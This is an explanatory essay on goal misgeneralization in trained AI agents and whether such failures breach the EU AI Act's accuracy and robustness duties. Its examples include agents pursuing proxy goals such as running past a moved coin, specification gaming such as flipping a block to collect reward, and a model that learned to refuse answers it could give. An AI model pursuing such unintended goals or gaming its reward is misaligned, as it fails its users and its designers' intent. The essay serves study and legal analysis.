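# Would known cases of goal misgeneralization breach accuracy and robustness rules for AI?

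## What goal misgeneralization is and which failures it excludes

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program usually ran past it to the end of the level. The program still cleared the obstacles on the way, so it had not lost its skill. The reward was also correct, since only the coin earned points. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct.

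The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be accurate and robust. Whether goal misgeneralization would breach those requirements depends first on which failures count as goal misgeneralization, and researchers define the term more narrowly than the name suggests.

### Training, reward and distribution shift

The designers of a learning system build a program with many adjustable numbers, rather than writing down how it should behave. A training procedure then changes those numbers a little at a time until the program scores well on a set of examples. The coin agent learned by reinforcement learning. It acted in the game, and the designers' formula assigned a number, the reward, to what happened. Training shifts such an agent towards whatever behaviour gets more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent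 can observe. Other systems learn from labelled examples, such as an X-ray with the right diagnosis, and training uses the label in place of the reward.

A policy need not contain the reward formula. It only has to have scored well in the situations used in training, and the situations in which it is later used may differ, which is called a distribution shift. Koch and colleagues list some ordinary causes. A robot is trained in a simulator and then used in the real world, where the physics is slightly different. A factory controller is trained on runs of fixed length and then runs indefinitely, while conditions around it slowly change.

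Such a shift can do harm when two rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy case that can be worked by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past bookings. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features (cost, number of stops, whether it flies at night) and books the flight with the highest score. Alice's own weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant searches for any weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find +1, −5 and +2. Here is the calculation for one of the two bookings it learned from.

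| Flight on offer | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's flight first and give the same result for her other booking, so the assistant makes no mistakes on correct data. But if it has to choose between a cheap non-stop flight by day and an expensive one at night, it will book the night flight, which Alice would avoid.

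### The definition

Shah and colleagues build their definition from two notions, capability and goal. A system is capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning may be a better prompt or further training on a little data. The idea comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which used it to define when a code-writing model produces worse code than it could. That paper counts a latent capacity as a capability if some technique brings it out without adding anything new.

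The flight assistant illustrates this notion of capability. If tuning it means resetting its three weights, it is capable of picking the most expensive flight on any list, because weights of 1, 0 and 0 would make it do so. It is not capable of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. Shah and colleagues call the notion provisional, and it is the weak point in their definition because nobody has specified how much data counts as a little. A system that needs thousands of examples to correct it could be classed as either capable or not capable.

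A goal, in their sense, is a task that the system's behaviour can be read as performing well without further tuning. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and those that fit in training may differ from those that fit in use. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or desire to reach it, so it can be applied without looking inside the network. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", and Koch and colleagues take the same view, that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does.

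Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system has the capabilities required for the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal, the misgeneralized one, and not the intended goal.

For their own examples Shah and colleagues set three working criteria:

- **Misgeneralization.** The system behaves well in the training setting and badly in the new one, with no chance to adapt first.
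- **Robust capabilities.** It visibly keeps clear skills in the new setting.
- **Attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the best possible in the new setting.

The word "non-trivial" matters because any behaviour succeeds perfectly at the task of producing that behaviour. The criteria are also easier to check than the definition and do not quite match it. Observation is enough to show that the coin agent clears obstacles, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether a little tuning would send it to the coin.

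The definition doesn't say how badly the system must perform. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the idea formally and require the system's policies in the new setting to be "very suboptimal" by the training objective, but they don't set a threshold either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring from the optimum at all, since a result short of the best can still be good. They would call an outcome detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened had nobody deployed the agent. By that measure, an agent that merely misses a coin is useless but not detrimental.

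### Why the failure is possible but not certain

Koch and colleagues think goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be diverse enough to build skills that survive a change of setting, because an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise a sequence of moves and fail when anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy, another measure of success that roughly tracks the true reward in training but diverges from it later. For the coin agent, the proxy is reaching the end of the level.

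They add that these conditions are "by no means sufficient". Both are easy to meet, because almost every practical task calls for diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. When the coin is always at the end of the level, a policy that seeks the coin receives the same reward as one that seeks the end. Which policy the system learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of the network and its training method to favour some solutions over others, and partly on chance. Koch and colleagues expect the system to learn a proxy more often if the proxy is simpler than the true reward, gives reward more frequently, or is easier for the system to predict.

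Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result of this kind. They call a game level "distinguishing" if some policy that scores perfectly on the proxy loses more than C of the true return there, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all the other levels they consider, every policy that is perfect on the proxy is also perfect on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in use. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score, and ε is the gap it tolerates. If α is no greater than ε, at least one policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short on the true goal by more than β times C.

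As an invented example, suppose the coin lies away from the end in 1 per cent of training levels and 90 per cent of levels in use, missing it loses more than 0.8 of a possible 1, and training tolerates a gap of 0.02. An acceptable policy then exists that loses more than 0.72 in use, even though the training data contained levels that would have exposed it. But the theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise a possibility and do not model inductive bias. Friedl and colleagues also show only a possibility, in a different setting where training cannot tell two sharply different goals apart. If the training method would accept any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one with the wrong goal, even when the feedback is entirely correct.

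Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some on a single object and most on two in succession. They then put 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, across 276 pairings. A simple ranking of the objects predicted the favourite in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairings, though nothing in training had required a ranking. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through a second stage that no longer rewarded them, so knowing that the last stage rewarded the right thing is not enough to predict what the agent will pursue. The particular preferences found in these toy mazes may not carry over to larger systems.

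### Lost skills

A system can also fail in a new setting by losing its skill, which is called a capability failure. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional landscape. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. As in goal misgeneralization, the training feedback was correct and the result was poor, but no goal fits the behaviour.

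Their definition also excludes systems that coherently do something else because they could not manage the intended task in the new setting, even with tuning. In this respect it is stricter than the definition of Koch and colleagues, which requires only that the agent act towards a goal and earn low reward. Koch and colleagues later added a formal test that compares agents with devices.

A low score alone doesn't show that a model has lost a skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model that mixed two behaviours. One answered multiple-choice questions under label A and refused them under label B; the other did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers only under label A. Accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but on the same questions under label B it fell from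 40 per cent to zero, because the model had adopted the first behaviour and refused to answer. The network still had the ability to answer. The set-up is deliberately artificial, and refusing is a goal only in a weak sense, but someone who measured only accuracy under label B could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from lost capability in systems that only classify. Mikulik (2019) made the distinction early, in *2-D Robustness*: away from its training data, a system may break, or it may competently achieve a different objective. In the comments, one reader's example of pure capability loss was a classifier that mislabels a picture of a panda. Another asked why this was not a case of the wrong objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A researcher replied that one can redescribe any blunder as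 success at some odd goal, but that experiments with fine-tuning or prompting often reveal which kind of failure it was. This is close to the notion of capability that Shah and colleagues later adopted, and it is probably the best test available, though it requires access to the model.

### Wrong feedback

Goal misgeneralization also excludes specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as satisfying the literal objective without achieving what the designers intended. In an example from Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* (Google DeepMind), the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block above a certain height. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Shah and colleagues call this kind of feedback incorrect, because the agent could collect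 the reward without stacking anything. They call the kind in the coin game underspecified, because the reward was right but fitted more than one goal.

Koch and colleagues give a way to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization in a footnote. A system that games its specification scores highly on its training reward, while one with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on that reward in the new setting because it pursues a different goal. This check works only if the reward is still defined and correct in the new setting.

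Classifying a failure requires knowing what the training feedback was, because different faults can produce the same behaviour. If the designers of the coin game had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, assuming the coin would always be there, the agent would have run past a moved coin in just the same way, but the fault would have been in the reward. Shah and Krakovna ask their students two questions: was the training data incorrect, and did the system act competently towards a goal? If both answers are yes, the failure is specification gaming. If both are no, it is a capability failure. If the first is no and the second is yes, it is goal misgeneralization. They also allow the answer "it depends" when there is too little information. That will often be the answer to the first question for commercial systems, since companies seldom publish the feedback they trained on.

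### The name, and the link to robustness

The idea was described before it was called "goal misgeneralization". Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, named the two sides of Mikulik's distinction. A system has "capability robustness" if it keeps performing well on whatever objective its behaviour reveals, and "objective robustness" if that objective stays in line with the one it was trained on. Koch and colleagues followed this usage and first wrote of "objective robustness failures". In the 2022 version of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which has Langosco as first author, they adopted the current term from Rohin Shah, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. The term now appears in official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "goal misspecification" from "goal misgeneralisation" and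 illustrates the second with the coin agent.

The older name had the advantage of including the word "robustness". Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures and a subproblem of robustness, and Koch and colleagues place it under out-of-distribution generalization, the problem of performing well on data unlike the training data. But a robustness failure in the researchers' sense does not automatically breach the AI Act's robustness duty. The researchers mean performance after any kind of distribution shift, including shifts they engineered to bring the failure out, while the Act requires a system with a stated purpose to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

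## What the accuracy and robustness duties require

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, sets detailed product requirements for high-risk systems, and imposes only transparency duties, or none, on most other systems. *Article 15* sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which apply only to high-risk systems.

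A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU product-safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one (Annex I lists the laws). It may also serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as deciding university admissions or rating a person's creditworthiness. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

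The duties fall on the provider, which *Article 3* of the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A laboratory that trains an agent and only publishes a paper about it has not placed the agent on the market or put it into service.

The parts of the Act differ in legal weight. The articles are binding, and the annexes fill in their details. The recitals, numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, explain the reasons for them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), the closest legal study of Article 15 so far, describes recitals as not strictly binding. This matters here because the wording that best fits goal misgeneralization is in a recital.

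### Accuracy and the intended purpose

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act gives no figure for any of the three and does not define accuracy. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct, but it can also mean good performance in general, which engineers measure in many ways. Nolte and colleagues think Article 15 uses the wider sense because its third paragraph refers to "relevant accuracy metrics" in the plural. They conclude that the provider chooses the metric.

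The choice of metric can hide a failure. The robustness guide by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of a system that detects false reports made to the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 reports are false. On its test data the system catches 40 of them and flags no honest reports, so 99 per cent of its answers are correct. Under new conditions it catches only 10. Its accuracy is still 96 per cent, but the share of false reports it catches has fallen from 80 per cent to 20. A provider who declared only accuracy would seem to have a robust system.

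The definition of performance limits this freedom. Article 3 defines it as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and the amended text keeps this wording. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, with its context and conditions, in the instructions, technical documentation, and sales material or statements. A provider who describes narrow conditions in the manual but advertises wider ones therefore can't rely on the manual alone.

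The intended purpose usually matches the intended goal, which is what the designers rewarded in training, but the two can differ. If a company sold the coin agent as a tool for collecting coins wherever they lie, the agent would fail its purpose as soon as the coin moved, even if it still jumped well. If the company had specified only levels with the coin at the end, levels with the coin elsewhere would fall outside the conditions of use.

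Article 15(3) requires providers to declare a system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74 urges them to do so clearly and without misleading statements. Providers must also draw up technical documentation. Under point 3 of Annex IV, this must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it is meant to be used and the overall accuracy expected for its intended purpose. It must also describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes". So a provider who knows that a system relies on a proxy, and can foresee the unintended results, must document them even if the average score is high. An overstated accuracy figure may breach the declaration duty even if the actual level would have been appropriate.

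Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make the meaning of "appropriate" more definite, but it places no duty on providers.

### Consistent performance

Paragraph 1 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere, which may mean the same thing or may cover only the period of operation. They suggest a statistical reading of consistency, in which engineers track a metric such as accuracy over time and calculate its variance, a measure of how far it strays from its average. A system with low variance would count as consistent. Some variation is unavoidable because chance affects both training and the data the system receives, and how much to tolerate depends on the context.

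Goal misgeneralization can make performance vary between places as well as over time. Suppose the report-screening system learned to rely on wording peculiar to the police force whose files it was trained on, so it works well for that force and badly for a second one. Its score at each force might stay level for years. Paragraph 1 doesn't settle whether a stable gap between places counts as inconsistency. But Recital 74 ties consistent performance to the intended purpose, and if the provider sold the system for use by both forces, it makes little sense to call it consistent when it works well for only one.

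### Errors, faults and inconsistencies

The robustness duty itself is in paragraph 4, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or its environment, particularly through its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this.

A misgeneralized goal is hard to classify as an error, fault or inconsistency. No part of the coin agent broke, and it followed the rule it had learned without mistakes. A provider could argue that paragraph 4 covers failed sensors, corrupted files and contradictory inputs, but not a system that pursues the wrong goal without malfunctioning.

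Recital 75 weakens the argument considerably. It extends resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from limitations in the system or its environment, such as errors, faults, inconsistencies and "unexpected situations". Paragraph 4 does not mention unexpected situations, and the term describes a moved coin well. "Undesirable behaviour" is also broad enough to cover a system that keeps its skill but uses it to do something unwanted.

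There is some support in the history of the text. Recital 27 refers to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Nolte and colleagues treat these guidelines as the conceptual basis of the Act, and say that technical robustness in them means that systems "reliably behave as intended". They match the legal term to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, the ability to keep performing despite noise or distribution shift. In one of their examples, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that changes the format of the images. They offer the match as an explanatory aid, so it is only as authoritative as its reasoning, but shifts of this kind also bring out misgeneralized goals.

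It is more natural to read "error" as covering a wrong result whether or not a component failed. That is the word's ordinary meaning, and the recital presents all four items as examples of a wider class. A provider could argue that the legislators put "unexpected situations" in the recital but left them out of the binding paragraph, perhaps on purpose. No court has settled the matter, since the duties do not apply yet.

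Recital 37 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation that amends the Act, is better evidence that the high-risk requirements as a whole cover unpredictable behaviour than that Article 15 leaves it out. It lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks those requirements address, beside "poor robustness or accuracy", bias, attacks and lack of transparency. If the items are separate, unpredictable behaviour is something other than poor robustness, and another requirement deals with it. But the items overlap, since a biased system is often inaccurate, and the recital's purpose is to explain how the Act complements product-safety law.

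### How much resilience is enough

The Act seems to set two levels of robustness, "appropriate" in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues reconcile them by treating the first as a general principle that the second makes specific. On their reading, an appropriate level of robustness is the highest one possible.

This standard would be very strict on its own, but other articles soften it. Under Article 8, providers must meet all the high-risk requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A technique that works in one research paper may not qualify. Minimax-regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed against goal misgeneralization, probably doesn't qualify yet, but testing a system on data from the places where it will run is ordinary practice. What counts as possible will expand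 as the acknowledged state of the art advances.

Article 8 also refers to the risk management system under Article 9, which requires providers to strike an appropriate balance when implementing measures and allows some residual risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues infer that providers must regularly reassess the level of robustness and weigh it against the other requirements. The legal article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise argues for adjusting controls, including technical robustness, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. On either account, a single bad outcome does not prove a breach, because the provider may have done everything possible and still been left with a small risk that materialised.

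The requirements apply to the whole system, while researchers mostly study the model, the trained network inside it. A system also includes sensors, databases, user interfaces and the software that filters inputs and outputs. According to Nolte and colleagues, providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. A model with a misgeneralized goal could therefore be part of a compliant system if another component reliably caught its mistakes.

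### Redundancy and feedback loops

Under the second part of paragraph 4, providers can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 adds the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur or the system leaves boundaries set in advance.

Such measures work better when a system loses a skill than when it pursues the wrong goal. A backup model trained on the same data may well have learned the same proxy, in which case both models would give the same wrong output. An interruption mechanism needs a sign of trouble to trigger it, and a system that pursues a misgeneralized goal may give none. The coin agent passed the coin without pausing or crashing, so a mechanism that monitored its movements for anomalies would have let it continue. A mechanism that compared the level's layout with those from training might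 have stopped it.

The third part of paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loop. For instance, a lender's system gets repayment data only on the people it approves for loans. If it wrongly rejects a group, it never collects the evidence that would correct the error. A misgeneralized goal could become entrenched in the same way.

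Systems that stop learning at release can also change the conditions they work in. For example, film recommendations gradually change what viewers like, so new data increasingly differ from the data the system learned from. Paragraph 4 does not mention this case, but Nolte and colleagues think providers may still have to deal with it under paragraph 1, because it affects accuracy.

### Attacks by third parties

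Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The threats it lists include poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake.

Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness, which protects against unintentional causes, from cybersecurity, which protects against intentional ones. They admit that the Act's sources blur this distinction. Recital 27 places resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance under technical robustness, which they explain as a remnant of the 2019 guidelines. The EU's Cybersecurity Act counts unintentional events as cyberthreats too.

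Under Nolte and colleagues' division, goal misgeneralization falls under robustness because nobody intends it. It falls under cybersecurity when someone exploits it, for example by wording a false report so that the screening system classifies it as honest. Nolte and colleagues limit the term "model flaws" in paragraph 5 to flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability, because it appears among the cybersecurity rules, though on its own it could be read as describing any misgeneralized goal.

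They also notice that systems need only be "resilient" to attacks but "as resilient as possible" to errors, and suggest that providers have more control over unintentional causes than over attackers. This is only partly true of goal misgeneralization, because providers choose the training data and the tests but can't choose which of several equally successful rules the network learns.

### The NIST and ISO definitions

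The Act does not define accuracy or robustness, so technical documents are a natural place to look for definitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework. It took the definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

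Accuracy there means the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values accepted as true. NIST adds that accuracy figures should come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and should hold beyond the training conditions. A score from levels where the coin is always at the end would not satisfy this advice if the coin agent's users expected coins elsewhere.

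Robustness, which NIST also calls generalizability, is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition is much closer to the researchers' usage than paragraph 4 is. If performance means collecting coins, the coin agent isn't robust, even if nothing in it broke. NIST goes further than the Act by saying that systems should function appropriately even in uses that nobody initially anticipated. In unexpected settings, they should at least minimize potential harm to people.

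The NIST chapter also describes resilience, the word that Article 15 uses. Resilient systems can withstand "unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use". If Article 15 uses the word in that sense, resilience under paragraph 4 would cover the unexpected situations mentioned in recital 75. An American document does not determine what an EU regulation means, but its definitions are useful evidence of how engineers understand the terms, and they may influence the European standards.

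NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, so it has no binding force in the United States either. In August 2026, NIST's website still listed a revision as in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not affect the definitions of accuracy and robustness.

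### Dates and standards in December 2026

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider can be in breach of Article 15.

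Some systems will stay outside Article 15 for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model have a grace period until the provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus also moves machinery to the Machinery Regulation, into which the Commission must write corresponding requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial robot that misgeneralizes would therefore mostly fall under those requirements and not directly under Article 15.

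The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. The Act sets general requirements and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider who follows it then benefits from a presumption of conformity. The Commission had requested the standards by 30 April 2025. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) observes that without them, the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it remain underspecified, and providers have little concrete guidance on how to show that they comply.

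Plans for the Article 15 standards have since changed. In December 2025, AESIA expected one standard, prEN 18229-2, to cover both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The sheet listed the other parts of the series as logging and human oversight. The German standards body DIN has since opened separate projects for the two standards that matter most here, accuracy (part 4) and robustness (part 5). Both projects have a start date of 4 August 2026, only four months ago.

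Related standards are further along. Portail Qualité lists a published standard on quality management, EN 18286, and drafts on risk management, datasets and the evaluation of computer vision. It also lists the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Engineers can already use that series, but following an international standard does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity.

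### What the Spanish supervisor advises

Until the standards are ready, AESIA's guide is among the most detailed official advice on robustness. It grew out of Spain's pilot for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies practise compliance together with the authorities. The guide isn't binding and predates the Omnibus, but it comes from a supervisor and sets out what providers should test.

AESIA organises its advice around the system's domain, the range of inputs and conditions that belong to the intended purpose. Within the domain, a system should remain as accurate on new inputs as it was in testing. It should also detect when it has left the domain and, if robustness can't be guaranteed there, stop in a controlled manner. Providers should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human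 behaviour or interaction with other systems.

Two of the properties that AESIA recommends checking are closely related to the problem of wrong goals. One is relevance, the extent to which each input influences the output. Providers assess it to confirm that the "correct factors" support the system's accuracy. A classifier that reaches the right answer through a proxy would fail this check even with a perfect score. The other is reachability, which applies to systems that act step by step in an environment. Engineers test whether the system's decisions lead to the states it should reach and away from those it should avoid. A reachability test on levels with the coin in various places would have exposed the coin agent's wrong goal.

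The guide shows how a provider might test whether particular keywords trigger the report-screening system's classification. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5 per cent of the words in each, and checks how the system responds. This would probably expose a system that depends on a few words, but not one that had learned to go by, say, a report's length, which swapping words barely changes. Small changes to familiar examples tend to preserve whatever pattern the system uses as a proxy. AESIA acknowledges the related weakness that a guarantee from such a local test does not extend to other samples. It advises providers to make these tests as extensive as possible and also to verify behaviour across the whole range of valid inputs.

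AESIA distinguishes two kinds of drift that can occur after release. Data drift is a change in how often the system meets each input, and model drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. The coin agent met data drift, because the levels changed but getting the coin was still the right thing to do. The guide recommends monitoring for both kinds, alerting the people responsible, and shutting the system down automatically if they don't respond within a safe time.

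### Other duties that could catch a case

Article 15 is only one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which recital 66 lists together. Four other duties could catch a case of goal misgeneralization, whether or not it breaches Article 15:

- Data governance (Article 10): providers need training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, as the law firm CMS summarises it.
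- Risk management (Article 9): providers must identify risks in a continuous process and keep what remains of them acceptable.
- Human oversight (Article 14): providers must build in measures that let people supervise the system, including help with interpreting its outputs.
- Post-market monitoring (Article 72): providers must review experience from actual use to find out whether the system needs correction, and the Commission must publish guidance on their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

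## How to decide whether a case breaches a duty

A system can fail without its provider breaching the Act. Article 15 concerns how providers design and develop a system, and it requires an appropriate, not perfect, level of accuracy. The risk management rules in *Article 9* of the European Commission's consolidated text confirm this. Before release, providers must test a system against preset metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Such a threshold might be 95 correct answers in 100, so the legislators evidently expected compliant systems to give some wrong answers.

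Article 9 also accepts some residual risk, and its third paragraph excludes risks that providers cannot reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. But a provider can be in breach before anything goes wrong, for example by declaring an accuracy figure measured on unrealistic data.

An experiment in which a system pursues the wrong goal therefore doesn't settle whether a provider breached a duty. Five further questions do, taken in order:

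1. Scope: is the system high-risk, or what must one assume to bring it in?
2. Purpose: what intended purpose did the provider state, and does it cover the setting where the failure appeared?
3. Metric: does the declared metric fall in that setting?
4. Trigger: is the trigger an error, fault or inconsistency in the system or its environment, and was it foreseeable?
5. Prevention: could a known measure have prevented the failure at acceptable cost?

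Scope, purpose and prevention matter for both duties. Whether a case breaches the accuracy duty depends mainly on the metric, and whether it breaches the robustness duty depends mainly on the trigger. The Act contains no procedure for deciding whether a case breaches either duty. In May 2026 the Commission was still planning guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, so for now any procedure is an interpretation.

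### Scope

An AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk on that ground only if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain.

The Omnibus narrows the term "safety component". Under its seventh recital, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system that only assists users or makes a product more convenient has no such function, even inside a regulated product.

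Most documented cases of goal misgeneralization fall outside the rules because they involve research agents that nobody sold. To assess such a case anyway, we have to assume a provider and a high-risk use, while changing as little as possible about the system, its training and its failure. For a medical classifier, we need only assume that a company sells it to hospitals. A game agent requires a much larger assumption, so we can learn less about real products from the verdict.

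A company that did not develop a system already on the market can still take on the provider's obligations if it changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

### Stated purpose

According to the European Commission, a system's intended purpose matters both for classifying it and for assessing whether it complies. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use, its purpose will include high-risk uses. Excluding such uses in the terms of service won't help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

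These passages are about classification, but the same definition of intended purpose applies to compliance. A provider who advertises a classifier as suitable for any hospital has therefore probably made use in every hospital part of the classifier's intended purpose. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

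If the failure appeared outside the stated purpose, the declared accuracy was not meant to apply there. Using the system in that setting may still count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, whose risks providers must evaluate under Article 9. The article is less clear about whether they must also reduce those risks. Paragraph 2(d) requires measures against the risks from intended use, while paragraph 5(a) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, which would include those from misuse.

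### The declared metric

The simplest case is a system whose score in the new setting falls well below the figure in its instructions. Small differences can arise by chance. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time will usually get between 91 and 99 answers right in a sample of 100, so a score of 93 is no evidence that its accuracy has fallen.

A score can also stay the same because the provider already tested in the difficult setting and declared a low figure. The declaration is then accurate, but such a low level may not be appropriate. Or the score may stay the same because the metric doesn't capture the failure. If the coin agent's provider had declared the share of levels the agent completes, moving the coin would barely change the figure. A provider can't rely on a metric that doesn't reflect the intended purpose.

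Research papers report rewards or test scores, but research agents come without instructions for use. It is natural to assume that the provider would have declared the score from the training setting.

### Trigger and foreseeability

Goal misgeneralization often occurs without any malfunction. The robustness duty then applies only on the wider reading of "error", which includes a wrong result from a working system. That reading is the better working assumption, but an assessor whose verdict depends on it should state this.

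Foreseeability comes from Article 9, which requires providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm* compares this to negligence. The test is what a reasonable provider, with current knowledge of users and their surroundings, should predict. The risk of goal misgeneralization is foreseeable if the provider could expect the system to meet situations missing from the training data, even if it couldn't predict the exact goal the system would learn.

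Some changes after training are hard to foresee. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings in restaurants, and keeps booking tables when she wants video calls. They point out that nobody can vary all the countless features of the world that stay fixed during training. A provider in 2019 could hardly have tested for a pandemic, though it could have tested for a user who falls ill and wants to stay at home. It is fair to judge the provider by what it could have known at release, because people who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

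### Prevention and cost

Shah and colleagues describe several measures against goal misgeneralization, none of them a complete solution. The most direct is to train on more varied data. Another is to have the system keep many of the rules that fit the data, instead of just one, and ask a person whenever those rules give different answers. But if one differing answer is enough to make the system stop and ask, it may ask so often that it becomes useless.

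How much a provider must spend on such measures is disputed. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final text of Article 9 requires this "in as far as technically feasible", alongside an appropriate balance between the requirements. On one reading, a provider must take a measure only if it prevents more harm than it costs. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* favours a principle from safety engineering, under which a provider must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a measure costs €300,000 and prevents an expected €100,000 of harm. The provider could skip it on the first reading but might have to take it under the engineering principle, because a cost of three times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. The stricter principle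 fits better with the words "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4).

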